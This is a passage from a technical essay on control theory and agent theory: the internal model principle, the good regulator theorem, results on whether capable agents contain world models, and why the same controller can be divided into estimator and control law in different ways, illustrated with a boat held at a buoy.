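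However, a large network does not necessarily keep more information. Achille and Soatto measure a representation's size by its information content rather than its number of dimensions. They argue that ordinary training favours weights that contain little information, which limits what the activations retain about nuisances, but they show this only for tasks without dynamics. In contrast, the untrained memory in Wang, He and Jin's frozen random networks retained a lot about the past. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much irrelevant information a large trained agent keeps.

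Training on varied tasks also weakens this dependence. If the weights are 9 and 1 on half of the tasks and 1 and 9 on the others, and the agent must decide what to perceive before it knows which apply, it should divide its 2 bits equally. Both errors are then 0.25, and the loss on either task is 2.5, compared with 1.5 if the agent knew the weights in advance. The representation no longer favours either goal, but it can still omit anything that neither needs.

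## The internal model principle: regulators must model their disturbances

According to the *internal model principle*, under certain conditions, a controller that holds a quantity exactly on target must contain a part that behaves like whatever is pushing the quantity away. The separation principle only describes the best controller for a class of problems, so the internal model principle comes closer to proving that a controller needs a model to work.

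### A boat in a steady current

Let $x$ be the boat's distance east of the buoy, $u$ its thrust and $d$ a steady current:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + d.$$

The crew can see $x$ but does not know $d$, which is 1 metre per step. With the control law $u = -0.5x$, the boat settles where thrust and current cancel, at $0.5x = 1$, or 2 metres east of the buoy. A higher gain $g$ reduces the offset to $1/g$, but at a gain of 2 or more the boat overshoots too far to settle. The offset therefore stays above half a metre. No gain can remove it, because the boat needs thrust at the buoy to resist the current and this control law gives none there.

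Now let the controller also keep a running sum of its errors:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + x_t, \qquad u_t = -0.5x_t - 0.06z_t.$$

The sum stops changing only when $x$ is zero, so the boat can settle only at the buoy. The thrust there is $-0.06z$, which has to cancel the current, so $0.06z$ must equal 1. The table shows a boat that starts at the buoy with $z = 0$.

| Step | Distance without the sum | Distance with the sum | $0.06z$ |
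|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The controller started with no information about the current and ended up storing its strength.

A crew that had measured the current could get the same result without a running sum by using $u = -0.5x - 1$. But if the thruster then lost a fifth of its power, their boat would settle half a metre from the buoy. A boat with the running sum would still return to the buoy, because $0.06z$ would rise to 1.25 and compensate for the weaker thruster.

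### The principle and its premises

Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved a general version for linear systems. It has two premises:

- Regulation is perfect, which means that the error goes to zero for every disturbance and every reference signal (the target's path over time) in a given class.
- Regulation is robust, which means that the error still goes to zero after small changes in the system's parameters, such as the thruster's power.

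The controller must then use error feedback and contain, inside the feedback loop, a model of the dynamics that generate the disturbances and reference signals. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, adds that if the controller uses error feedback, perfect regulation alone implies an internal model.

"Model" here means only that part of the controller can follow the same rule as the disturbance. A steady current obeys $d_{t+1} = d_t$, and when the error is zero, the running sum likewise obeys $z_{t+1} = z_t$. Disturbances that follow other rules need other models. If the current strengthened by 0.1 at every step, the controller above would leave the boat 1.67 metres off, and it would need a second running sum, which adds up the values of the first, to remove the error. For a tidal current that swings back and forth, the controller needs a part that can oscillate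 at the frequency of the tide.

An engineer can build an internal model without intending to. In 1961, the controllers on the drilling vessel *Eureka* used one, a running total of the position error, long before Francis and Wonham proved the principle.

*About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (Bin, Astolfi and Marconi, 2020) states that an internal model is necessary and sufficient for robust tracking in linear systems. It describes a complete extension to nonlinear systems as an open problem, partly because uncertainty can be defined in so many ways. *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* (Sontag, 2003) calls the principle a "mold" for many possible theorems, each with its own technical assumptions.

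The model covers much less than a world model would. The running sum reflects the current, but the controller has no representation of the boat's weight or of how the sonar works. Even the current's strength isn't represented on its own, since the value of 1.25 also depended on the thruster. The sum feeds straight into the thrust, and nothing in the controller uses it to predict where the boat would go under a different plan.

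### The good regulator theorem

An older theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), concerns a system event $S$ and a regulator's response $R$, which together determine an outcome $Z$. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of $Z$, a measure of how unpredictable $Z$ is.

Suppose a gust pushes the boat east or west, and the regulator can fire a thruster in either direction. For a given gust, an optimal regulator might choose at random among several responses, but they must all lead to the same outcome. Otherwise, favouring one of them would make the outcome more predictable. The designer can therefore pick one response for each gust without loss, which makes $R$ a function of $S$. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

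The proof shows that at least one optimal regulator is a function of the system, but not that all are. Conant and Ashby acknowledge this and describe the exceptions as unnecessarily complex. Low entropy is also a strange standard for good regulation, because a regulator that steers a boat onto the same rock every time makes the outcome perfectly predictable.

The theorem's biggest weakness is that it counts any function from the system's state to the regulator's response as a model, even a constant one. A weathervane wired to the thruster would qualify, although it has no information about what the wind will do next. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024), imagines a golf green that slopes so that every putt goes in. The simplest optimal regulator there satisfies the theorem without modeling anything, because it always holds the putter at the same angle,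 wherever the hole is.

Conant and Ashby considered error feedback inferior because the regulator can respond to an error only after it occurs. The running sum shows that this drawback can be temporary. If the disturbance follows a fixed rule, the controller needs errors only until its internal model matches the disturbance.

### A version for any deterministic system

Wonham also gives a version of the internal model principle that needs only sets and functions, so it isn't limited to linear systems. An environment moves from state to state by a fixed rule, and some joint states of environment, controller and plant count as good. The theorem has four premises:

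- *Internal stability*: the system always ends up in a set of joint states that contains exactly one for each state of the environment.
- *Perfect regulation*: all the joint states in this set are good.
- *Error feedback*: while the joint state is good, the controller's next state depends only on its present one.
- *Detectability*: different environment states eventually lead to different controller states.

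Every environment state therefore has its own controller state, and the controller's states follow one another just as the environment's do. If two environment states shared a controller state, error feedback would make the controller go through the same sequence of states in both cases, which detectability rules out.

Alignment researchers took an interest in this version because it seems to let them infer a system's internal structure from its behaviour. A research fellow wrote the online explanation *The Internal Model Principle* to see whether the theorem could help with the agent-like structure problem, the question of when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like internal parts. The fellow's short answer was somewhere between "sort of" and "no". In the comments, a reader objected that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion. The fellow largely agreed, but replied that Wonham also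 claims the premises hold for real controllers.

It is doubtful that they do. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that error feedback in this sense often fails when there is noise. If "good" means within a metre of the buoy and the wind is gusty, the controller has to keep reacting to stay there, so its next state depends on more than its present one. They also find internal stability hard to justify in practice. Without it, they can still prove that the controller has a model, but it is a model of the whole system, including the controller itself.

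The theorem also leaves out much of what an agent does. It describes a controller that is already succeeding, whereas an agent has to get from bad states to good ones and presumably needs to represent the bad ones too. It excludes random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, because a controller that runs by itself cannot keep in step with them. It doesn't even require the controller to affect anything. A ship's clock could count as a model of a lighthouse lamp that turns once a minute, because the two stay in step, even though the clock would keep running as before if the keeper stopped the lamp.

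Thobani gives two counterexamples of this kind. In the first, a bicycle rides over bumps that level out. The length of its suspension spring mirrors the height of the ground, and the spring meets all four premises, but only because the ground presses on it. One could exclude this case by adding a premise that the environment must not affect the controller while regulation is perfect. In reply, Thobani describes a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed. Radioactive decay inside the rock serves as a clock. The rock's position and the time together determine the height of every later wave, so with a suitable grouping of its states the rock meets the theorem's definition of a model.

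Thobani concludes that a genuine model must make predictions that an agent can use. The running sum does better on this test than the spring or the rock. If the sonar failed and the controller treated the error as zero, the thruster would keep cancelling the current as long as the current didn't change. So the triviality objection defeats the general claim that good control requires a genuine model, but it doesn't show that every internal model an engineer builds is trivial.

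### Models that an observer attributes

Baltieri and colleagues also ask whether these internal models are related to the beliefs of a Bayesian agent. They take each controller state to represent the set of all world states that can accompany it. Suppose the current alternates between east and west, the controller alternates with it, and a lamp on the shore blinks independently. When the controller is in its "east" state, its belief is that the current runs east and the lamp may be on or off.

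They prove that these sets change as Bayesian filtering requires, in a form that tracks what is possible rather than how probable it is. But this filtering is very limited, because observations never alter the beliefs and the beliefs of different controller states never overlap. In the tiger problem, by contrast, every sound changes the agent's belief, and beliefs of 0.5 and 0.85 both allow for a tiger behind either door. The running-sum controller does use its observations, but mainly while approaching the buoy, before the theorem applies.

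Baltieri and colleagues stress that by "model" they mean a map between descriptions of two systems. Whoever describes the systems defines this map, and it need not correspond to a mechanism inside the controller.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, make the observer's role explicit and need far fewer assumptions. An observer chooses a set $G$ of good joint states of agent and environment. The agent is a good regulator if $G$ contains a non-empty set $R$ of joint states that the system never leaves once it is there. When the agent is in state $x$, the observer can attribute two things to it:

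$$\text{belief: } \{y : (x,y) \in R\}, \qquad \text{norm: } \{y : (x,y) \in G\}.$$

The belief is the set of environment states $y$ that the agent considers possible, and the norm is the set it finds acceptable.

Imagine a device with two settings, "push west" and "push east", each of which moves the boat 1 metre. After each push, a sensor reports which side of the buoy the boat is on, and the device switches to the setting that will push it back. If the boat starts half a metre east of the buoy with the device set to "push west", it will alternate forever between half a metre east and half a metre west. If the observer counts anything within a metre of the buoy as good, $R$ contains two joint states, one for each setting. In the "push west" setting, the device believes that the boat is half a metre east, and its norm is that the boat should be within a metre of the buoy.

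Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when these beliefs are consistent and always satisfy the norm. Beliefs are consistent if, after each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every state compatible with the old belief and the reading. It may include more, because the agent can forget. The proof is short because the system never leaving $R$ is the same thing as the belief never excluding the true state.

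The theorem covers every good regulator in deterministic systems with discrete time steps, including agents that can't see their whole environment. It can be this general because it allows trivial models. A doorstop has only one state, so its belief never changes, however complicated the door's movements are, while a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues see this as a difference of degree in how closely an agent's internal state is intertwined with its environment, but they don't offer a way to measure it.

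The theorem also separates the agent's goal from its beliefs, but only in the observer's description. The device contains only one switch. The observer supplied the goal by choosing $G$, and another observer who counted anything within 5 metres as good could attribute a different norm to the same device with the same beliefs.

### The goal inside the internal model

In the linear theory, the goal enters as a reference signal. Astolfi, Praly and Marconi (2022) note that control theorists usually assume that a single known system generates both the references and the disturbances. The internal model must therefore reproduce the dynamics of both.

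The running sum can settle at the same value for a moving goal as for a disturbance. Suppose there is no current, but the boat has to follow a buoy that someone is towing west at 1 metre per step. Relative to the buoy, the boat drifts 1 metre east at every step, as it did in the current. The equation for the error is the same, so $0.06z$ again settles at 1. A researcher who found this value could not tell which of the two it reflected.

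An engineer could build the same controller with a separate estimator. Let the estimator store an estimate $\hat d$ of the current and, after each step, correct it by a fraction $\ell$ of the difference between the boat's actual and predicted positions. The control law is $u = -Kx - \hat d$. If the boat starts at the buoy with $\hat d = 0$, the thrust works out as

$$u_t = -(K + \ell)x_t - K\ell z_t.$$

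With $K = 0.3$ and $\ell = 0.2$, the coefficients are 0.5 and 0.06, so this controller gives the same thrust as the running sum at every step. If the owner later wanted gentler corrections, with $K = 0.2$, an engineer would change one number in the version with the estimator. In the running-sum version, the engineer would have to change both coefficients, to 0.4 and 0.04, because each combines the control gain with the estimator's gain.

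Both versions satisfy the internal model principle, which requires only that the loop contain a model of the current. The principle gives no reason to expect that model to be separate from the goal.

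## Competence at many goals and the need for a reusable model

An agent with one fixed goal can often do without a model of its world. The light boat has dynamics $x' = Ax + bu$ with $A = b = 1$. At a fuel price of $r = 2$, its crew needs only the rule $u = -0.5x$, which they can follow out of habit without knowing $A$ or $b$.

If $r$ rises to 12, the best gain falls to 0.25. A crew that has to cope with any price could memorise a gain for each one, but the list would grow with every new price. It could instead store just two numbers, $A$ and $b$, and calculate the gain for whatever price it hears.

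### How much one goal reveals

A *goal-conditioned policy* receives its goal as an input. It has the form $a = \pi(h, g)$, where $h$ is the history so far and $g$ is the goal, so the same network can pursue different goals at different times.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for one fixed reward contains $n \log m$ bits of information about a world with $n$ states and $m$ actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. If the world is deterministic, a full table of its dynamics takes 432 bits, because it has 100 entries that each specify one of 20 next states. A list of the best action in every state for each of 20 destinations takes 929 bits, so the dynamics are more compact to store for this many goals.

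In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn the expected future reward of each action. In a maze with one rewarded square, this value depends only on the distance to that square, so it can't show which of two equally distant squares an action leads to. The values for a second goal elsewhere in the maze can distinguish the two squares.

If the dynamics are random, the guarantee for a finite world generally needs at least as many goals as there are states, though far fewer can be enough in practice. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move a simulated arm to target positions, then extracted a model of the arm's dynamics from the agent's values. With only four training goals, the model was accurate enough to plan almost optimally for target speeds, which the agent was never trained to reach. A goal about position still requires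 information about speed, as with the boat's position cost.

### Reading probabilities from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that one can recover the dynamics from a sufficiently capable agent's choices alone. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states, and the agent sees the current one.
- Every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change.
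- There are at least two actions, and the agent does not choose at random.
- For every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

Goals consist of sub-goals such as "eventually reach the fuel dock" or "be at the buoy on the next step". A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives joined by "or", and the proof uses these alternatives as bets.

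Suppose a researcher wants to know the probability $p$ that full thrust from the fuel dock takes the boat to the buoy on the next step. The researcher gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- Start by thrusting west. Then try the manoeuvre ten times, with at most $k$ successes.
- Start by thrusting east. Then try the manoeuvre ten times, with more than $k$ successes.

The agent cannot change the probability that the manoeuvre succeeds. It only has to keep returning to the dock, so its first action is a bet on the number of successes. If $p$ is 0.7, the probabilities are as follows.

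| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | east |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | east |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | west |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | west |

The researcher raises $k$ until the agent switches. An optimal agent switches at 7, so the researcher estimates $p$ as $(7 - \tfrac12)/10 = 0.65$. With 100 attempts, it switches at 70, and the estimate is 0.695. An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ may bet on the less likely side if that side is at least half as likely as the other. This agent could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate would be between 0.55 and 0.75.

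For goals of depth up to $n$, Richens and colleagues prove that the error satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Even an agent that often fails must therefore encode accurate dynamics if it keeps the same relative success rate on very long goals. It can still misjudge the probability of rare events, because a small absolute error can be large relative to a tiny probability.

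One-step goals give no such bound. To reach the buoy on the next step, an agent only has to know which action is most likely to take it there. It would make the same choice whether the chances were 90% and 10% or 20% and 19%. Its choice can't rule out any value for a particular action's probability, because the other actions might all have the same probability, and then any choice would be optimal. Longer goals are more informative because a researcher can use them to compare an action's success rate with a chosen number instead of with another action's success rate.

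In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. For agents trained on 10,000 random steps, the mean error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 200. These agents had explicit world models and planned with them, so the experiment shows that the extraction works but does not show that agents without an explicit model develop one.

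### Hidden states and average performance

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state. The result holds even if all states look alike, because the goals still refer to the true states. The agent needs to know the probabilities to choose the option more likely to succeed, although it may never find out whether it succeeded. If the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent would not need to know the hidden dynamics.

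Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, drops the requirement that the agent do reasonably well on every goal. It is enough for its average *regret* to be low, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible chance of success, as a fraction of that chance. Each goal is a bet on what the agent would observe after a given sequence of actions. If the event has probability $\tfrac12 + m$ or $\tfrac12 - m$ and the agent bets wrongly with probability $w$, its regret is

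$$\delta = w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

For an event with a probability of 80%, the regret is $0.75w$, so a regret of 3% means that the agent bets wrongly 4% of the time.

To do well at these bets, an agent must also remember enough about its past observations. In the tiger problem, suppose one agent has heard left, left and another has heard right, right, right, left. Both last heard the tiger on the left, but the chance of hearing it there again is 83% for the first agent and 17% for the second. An agent that remembers only the last sound must bet the same way in both situations. Its chance of success therefore averages 50%, a regret of 40% relative to the 83% that was possible.

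Nayebi's no-aliasing theorem generalises this example. Let $q$ be the probability that, for a randomly drawn pair of histories and a bet on an event, the agent has the same memory after both histories even though the event's probability is at least $\tfrac12 + \gamma$ after one and at most $\tfrac12 - \gamma$ after the other. The agent's average regret is at least $q\,c(\gamma)/2$, where $c(\gamma) = 4\gamma/(1+2\gamma)$. An agent with low average regret can therefore rarely have the same memory after two histories that call for opposite, confident bets.

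A correct even-odds bet shows only whether a probability is above or below one half. To estimate the probability itself, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent has no regret across ten lotteries with evenly spaced chances of winning, the root-mean-square error of the estimate is at most 0.05.

### What the modularity corollary guarantees

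Nayebi applies the no-aliasing theorem to bets that fall into separate blocks, such as bets about the boat's position and bets about its fuel. Let $p_i$ be the share of bets in block $i$ and $\bar\delta$ the average regret over all blocks. If $q_i$ is the probability of a confusion, defined as above but with bets from block $i$ alone, then

$$q_i \le \frac{2\bar\delta}{p_i\,c(\gamma)}.$$

Nayebi calls this *informational modularity*. As regret goes to zero, the agent's memory must preserve the distinctions that matter within every block. With $\bar\delta = 0.01$ and $c(\gamma) = 0.79$, confusions occur at most 5% of the time in a block with half the bets. For a block with 1% of the bets, the bound is above 100%, so the corollary guarantees nothing.

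The corollary does not imply that separate circuits exist. One network could store position $p$ and fuel $f$ in separate units, while another stored $p + f$ in one unit and $p - f$ in the other. Both preserve every distinction, but in the second network, damage to either unit would affect both kinds of bet. In the discussion, Nayebi lists modular specialisation among the "inevitable structural consequences of task competence". If this means separate circuits, the claim goes beyond the corollary.

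The theorem also assumes part of the separation between goal and world model. In Nayebi's setup, memory depends only on the history, and the policy then combines that memory with the goal. This is reasonable if the agent learns its goal only after gathering its observations. An agent that knew its goal earlier could ignore whatever the goal did not require.

Competence at a narrow range of tasks implies only a partial world model. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves that an agent that achieves a limited set of intended outcomes must encode a model covering the actions relevant to those outcomes.

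### Recovering a model without finding one inside

These theorems show that a model can be recovered from an agent's behaviour, but that model may not exist as a separate part of the agent. Similarly, someone could estimate the length of the lunar month from a book of tide tables, even if the book contained no separate model of the Moon's orbit. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. Their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". They still prove more than the good regulator theorem does, since a constant response would not pass their test.

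A table could even pass the test for the world with 20 states and 5 actions. That world has 2,000 possible transitions, and testing each at 100 values of $k$ takes 200,000 bets. The table would need one bit per bet, or 25 kilobytes, which is much less than a large network can store.

Memorisation becomes less plausible if the agent also succeeds at goals it never met in training. It then needs knowledge that carries over from old goals to new ones, and the obvious candidate is knowledge of the dynamics. But the agent need not consult this knowledge as a model separate from its policy. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes how conditional prediction can unify world modelling and policy learning without separate models. For example, one network could use the same weights to predict the next observation from an action, or the action from a desired observation.

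### A goal written as one vector

Engineers can build an agent that accepts any reward through a single, identifiable input. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, do this with *forward-backward representations*. The agent first explores without any reward and learns two functions, $F$ and $B$. When someone specifies a reward $r$, the agent averages over the states and actions in its training data to get a vector, which it then uses to choose actions:

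$$z = E\left[r(s,a)\,B(s,a)\right], \qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z.$$

The method works because an action's value is the sum, over all situations, of the reward in each situation times the expected time the agent will spend in it, with later time discounted. Training makes $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a')$ approximate this discounted time for the policy $\pi_z$, relative to how common the situation is in the data. Multiplying by the reward and averaging over the data then gives the value estimate $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. If $F$ and $B$ are exact, the resulting policy is optimal for every reward, and the agent never has to plan.

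An example harbour has a west, a middle and an east berth. Each thrust moves the boat one berth, and the discount factor is 0.75. In the simplest version, $z$ lists the reward at each berth and $F$ lists the discounted time the boat will spend there. The table gives $F$ for a boat that starts in the middle.

| Rewarded berth | First thrust | Time at west, middle and east berths |
|---|---|---|
| west | west | 3, 1, 0 |
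| west | east | 1.69, 1.56, 0.75 |
| east | west | 0.75, 1.56, 1.69 |
| east | east | 0, 1, 3 |

If the reward is 1 per step at the west berth, thrusting west is worth 3 and thrusting east is worth 1.69. $B$ is the same for both goals, but $F$ differs because, after a first thrust to the east, the boat turns back if the reward is in the west and stays if it is in the east. An operator can therefore change the goal by changing $z$, but $F$ combines the harbour's dynamics with the behaviour that suits a particular goal, so it is not a model of the harbour alone.

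The vector also has too few dimensions to capture every reward. The agent treats any part of a reward that is uncorrelated with $B$ as zero, so an agent whose features omitted fuel use would ignore a penalty for using fuel. In the experiments, about 100 dimensions were enough for navigation, although the method blurred rewards over neighbouring places.

How an agent represents its goal can also affect what it can do. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that a goal representation may be perfect for predicting values but useless for choosing actions. A crew told only that its new mooring is 5 metres away can work out how long the trip will take, but not whether to go east or west.

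Hyeon and colleagues found a similar failure in simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves cubes. Controllers that used goal representations learned from values succeeded much less often than ones whose representations were trained along with the actions. Planning errors could not explain the difference, because the researchers gave the controllers correct intermediate goals. The values were also reliable, since they nearly always rose along the path to the goal. A researcher could find a representation in a network that perfectly predicts progress toward the goal and still not have found the information the agent uses to decide where to go.

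### Do varying goals produce modules?

Touati and Ollivier designed the goal's entry point themselves. An older question is whether training can produce a comparable division on its own. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon proposed that modular networks evolve when the overall goal keeps changing but its sub-goals stay the same. For instance, a network might first have to report whether an image has objects on both sides, and later whether it has an object on either side. Both tasks require detecting an object on the left, so a part that does only this would not need to change when the goal does.

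According to *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), simulated evolution supported the idea. Modular structures evolved when goals varied in this way, but not when goals stayed constant. Varying the goals in this way also sped up evolution, especially on harder problems, while changing them at random generally did not help. Modularity declined once the goals stopped varying. If gradient training behaves similarly, a long final phase of training on one goal could undo a separation that varied training had produced.

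Modularity may have causes other than varying goals. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) calls Kashtan and Alon's hypothesis a leading one but lists others, including the resources needed to build and maintain connections. *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022) describes an experiment in which networks evolved to detect objects on the left and right of an artificial retina. The task never changed, but networks selected for few connections as well as good performance became more modular and performed better.

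Later work found similar effects in trained networks. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) obtained modules with a training penalty based on noise. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) penalised connections in reinforcement-learning agents, and separate modules for horizontal and vertical navigation emerged as the penalty increased. As it increased further, the networks used only information about the goal, and eventually their performance collapsed.

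Training could separate a goal from a world model in the way Kashtan and Alon describe only if the goals varied while the dynamics stayed the same. The modules in the retina and navigation experiments instead correspond to parts of the task, such as left and right or horizontal and vertical. A module for horizontal navigation may contain both the goal's horizontal position and a model of how the agent moves horizontally, so even a clearly modular network can store its goal and world model together.

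## The same behaviour can be divided in different ways

It is tempting to argue from control theory to neural networks like this:

1. The optimal policy divides into an estimator and a control law.
2. Training has made the network's policy nearly optimal.
3. So the network contains an estimator and a control law.

The first premise is true of LQG problems, and of POMDPs if beliefs replace estimates. The second is often true. But the conclusion about the mechanism doesn't follow, because both premises describe only the policy, and a lookup table with no estimate in it could compute the same policy.

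The argument is weaker still if a network is only nearly optimal. For the one-dimensional boat with all quantities equal to 1, the best controller has an average cost of 2.236 per step. A controller without memory, which applies $u = -0.41y$ to the latest sonar reading, averages 2.261, about 1% more. So near-optimal performance on this task doesn't even show that a network combines readings over time.

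### Two crews, one controller

Exact optimality is not enough either. *Behavioral Feedback for Optimal LQG Control* writes the best LQG controller as a single recursion, as that paper (2022) does for any number of variables:

$$\hat x_{t+1} = (I - LC)(A - BK)\hat x_t + Ly_{t+1}, \qquad u_t = -K\hat x_t.$$

For a boat with $x' = x + u + w$ and $y = x + v$, multiplying the recursion by $-K$ removes the estimate altogether:

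$$u_t = (1-K)(1-L)\,u_{t-1} - KL\,y_t.$$

Swapping $K$ and $L$ leaves this formula unchanged. The table describes two crews whose gains are swapped. Before they got a reading of 10 metres, both crews expected to be at the buoy.

| | First crew | Second crew |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of distance relative to thrust, $Q/R$ | 4 | 1/4 |
| Variance of gusts relative to sonar errors, $W/V$ | 1/4 | 4 |
| Control gain $K$ | 0.828 | 0.390 |
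| Filter gain $L$ | 0.390 | 0.828 |
| Estimated distance after the reading | 3.90 | 8.28 |
| Thrust | −3.23 | −3.23 |

The first crew cares a lot about distance and distrusts its sonar, while the second cares little about distance and trusts its sonar. They disagree about where the boat is, but both follow $u_t = 0.105u_{t-1} - 0.323y_t$, so they will give the same thrust after any sequence of readings. The swap works because the Riccati equations for control and filtering have the same form. This is an instance of the duality that Kalman and Bucy formulated and that *Duality Between Estimation and Control* (1972) extends to systems with time delays.

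A recurrent network with one hidden unit could implement this rule with the weights 0.105 and −0.323, and training in either crew's situation could produce those weights. A researcher could work out from them that the two gains are 0.828 and 0.390, but nothing in the network determines which is the estimation gain and which is the control gain.

A linear probe would not settle the matter. A probe fitted in the first crew's waters would multiply the unit's activity by −1.21 to get the boat's distance, while one fitted in the second crew's waters would multiply it by −2.56. The network is the same in both cases, and the probes differ only because the gusts and sonar errors differ.

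### Rewriting a controller

Suppose a controller's hidden state follows $h_t = Fh_{t-1} + Gy_t$ and its action is $u_t = Hh_t$. For any invertible matrix $T$, a controller with hidden state $z = Th$ takes the same actions if its matrices are $TFT^{-1}$, $TG$ and $HT^{-1}$. Geadah, Arbelaiz and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations*, point out that someone who fits a model to outside measurements can therefore recover a hidden state only up to such a transformation. Networks with nonlinear units allow fewer of these transformations, but an engineer can usually still reorder or rescale the units without changing the actions.

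A change of coordinates can spread an estimate over every unit in the network, but it doesn't destroy the division, because the estimate is still a direction in the hidden state and researchers may be able to find it. The one-unit network is a harder case because its hidden state has only one direction, and both gains are combined in the same two weights.

Engineers also rewrite controllers to divide them into an estimator and a control law. According to *Observer Based Block Realizations of Stabilizing Output Controllers* (Antsaklis, 1987), a controller that stabilises a system can be written in this form. *Exact observer-based structures for arbitrary compensators* (Alazard and Apkarian, 1999) gives techniques for controllers of any size. The rewritten controller may also need a correction term that acts on the estimator's prediction errors.

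Alazard (2011), in *Synthèse de correcteur*, works through the method for a simplified rocket launcher. The original controller stores two numbers with no physical meaning. In the rewritten version they are estimates of the rocket's angle and of how fast the angle is changing. The method has three steps:

1. Find the rates at which disturbances die out when the controller is running, which engineers call the closed-loop poles.
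2. Assign some of these rates to the control law, some to the estimator and any that remain to the correction.
3. Solve for the gains that produce this assignment.

The engineer chooses which poles to assign to the control law and which to the estimator. The launcher's poles are −1, −2, −2 and −2. Alazard assigns −1 and −2 to the control law, which results in control gains of 3 and 3 and estimator gains of 4 and 5. Assigning it −2 and −2 instead results in control gains of 5 and 4 and estimator gains of 3 and 3. Both versions produce the same commands from the same measurements. The boat's swapped gains come from the same kind of choice, between a disturbance that shrinks to 0.172 of its size at each step and one that shrinks to 0.610.

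Friedland and colleagues proved in 1993 that a controller built from an estimator and a control law responds identically however the engineer distributes the poles. Bender (1994), in *Comments on "On a property of compensators designed by the separation principle"*, replied that the distribution can still make an important difference to how the whole system behaves. A limit on thrust could create such a difference. Suppose the thruster can move the boat only 2 metres when the crews order 3.23, and both crews use the actual thrust in their predictions. If the next reading is 2 metres, the three mechanisms that were indistinguishable under the original conditions steer the boat differently. The first crew orders a thrust of 1.61, the second orders 1.07, and the one-unit network, which stores only its own order, outputs 0.99.

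Some controllers can't be divided without adding parts. The rule $u_t = 0.5u_{t-1} - 0.5y_t$ brings a boat back to its buoy from 10 metres away, after overshooting by 2.5 metres. To divide it, an engineer would need two gains that add up to 1 and have a product of 0.5, but no two real numbers do. The engineer could still build an equivalent controller around an estimator by adding a correction with its own memory, but that controller would have parts that the original lacked. So the fact that a controller can be written in this form is poor evidence that it works that way.

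### Many costs for one control law

In 1964, Kalman posed the inverse problem of optimal control, which is to find every cost for which a given control law is optimal. The answer may be a family of costs, as with the two owners who counted the same position costs one step apart. The size of this family depends on what the observer can see. Geadah and colleagues show that if a system runs indefinitely and an observer sees only noisy measurements of its state, the observer can recover the closed-loop dynamics $A - BK$ but cannot separate $A$, $B$, $Q$ and $R$.

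The target can be ambiguous too. *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Tracking with Unknown Target States* (2024) notes that the actions stay the same if the target moves in a direction that doesn't affect the cost. If a boat's owner doesn't care which way it faces, a desired heading of north fits the boat's behaviour as well as one of south. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) finds that, for controllers that repeatedly plan a limited number of steps ahead, the costs consistent with the data may be few enough to list or may form a continuum.

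Doubling every reward changes no decision, so that ambiguity is harmless, but others matter more. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies agents that discount the future, as people seem to, by something other than a constant factor per step. It finds that such an agent's behaviour generally reveals too little about its reward to determine which policy would be optimal for it.

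A deadline can remove much of the ambiguity, because the best gain changes as the deadline approaches. Take the boat with all quantities equal to 1. Two steps before the end its gain is 0.6, and on the last step it is 0.5. Apart from gusts, the boat keeps 0.4 of its distance from the buoy after the earlier thrust and 0.5 after the later one. An observer who sees positions and thrusts can therefore write

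$$A - 0.6B = 0.4, \qquad A - 0.5B = 0.5,$$

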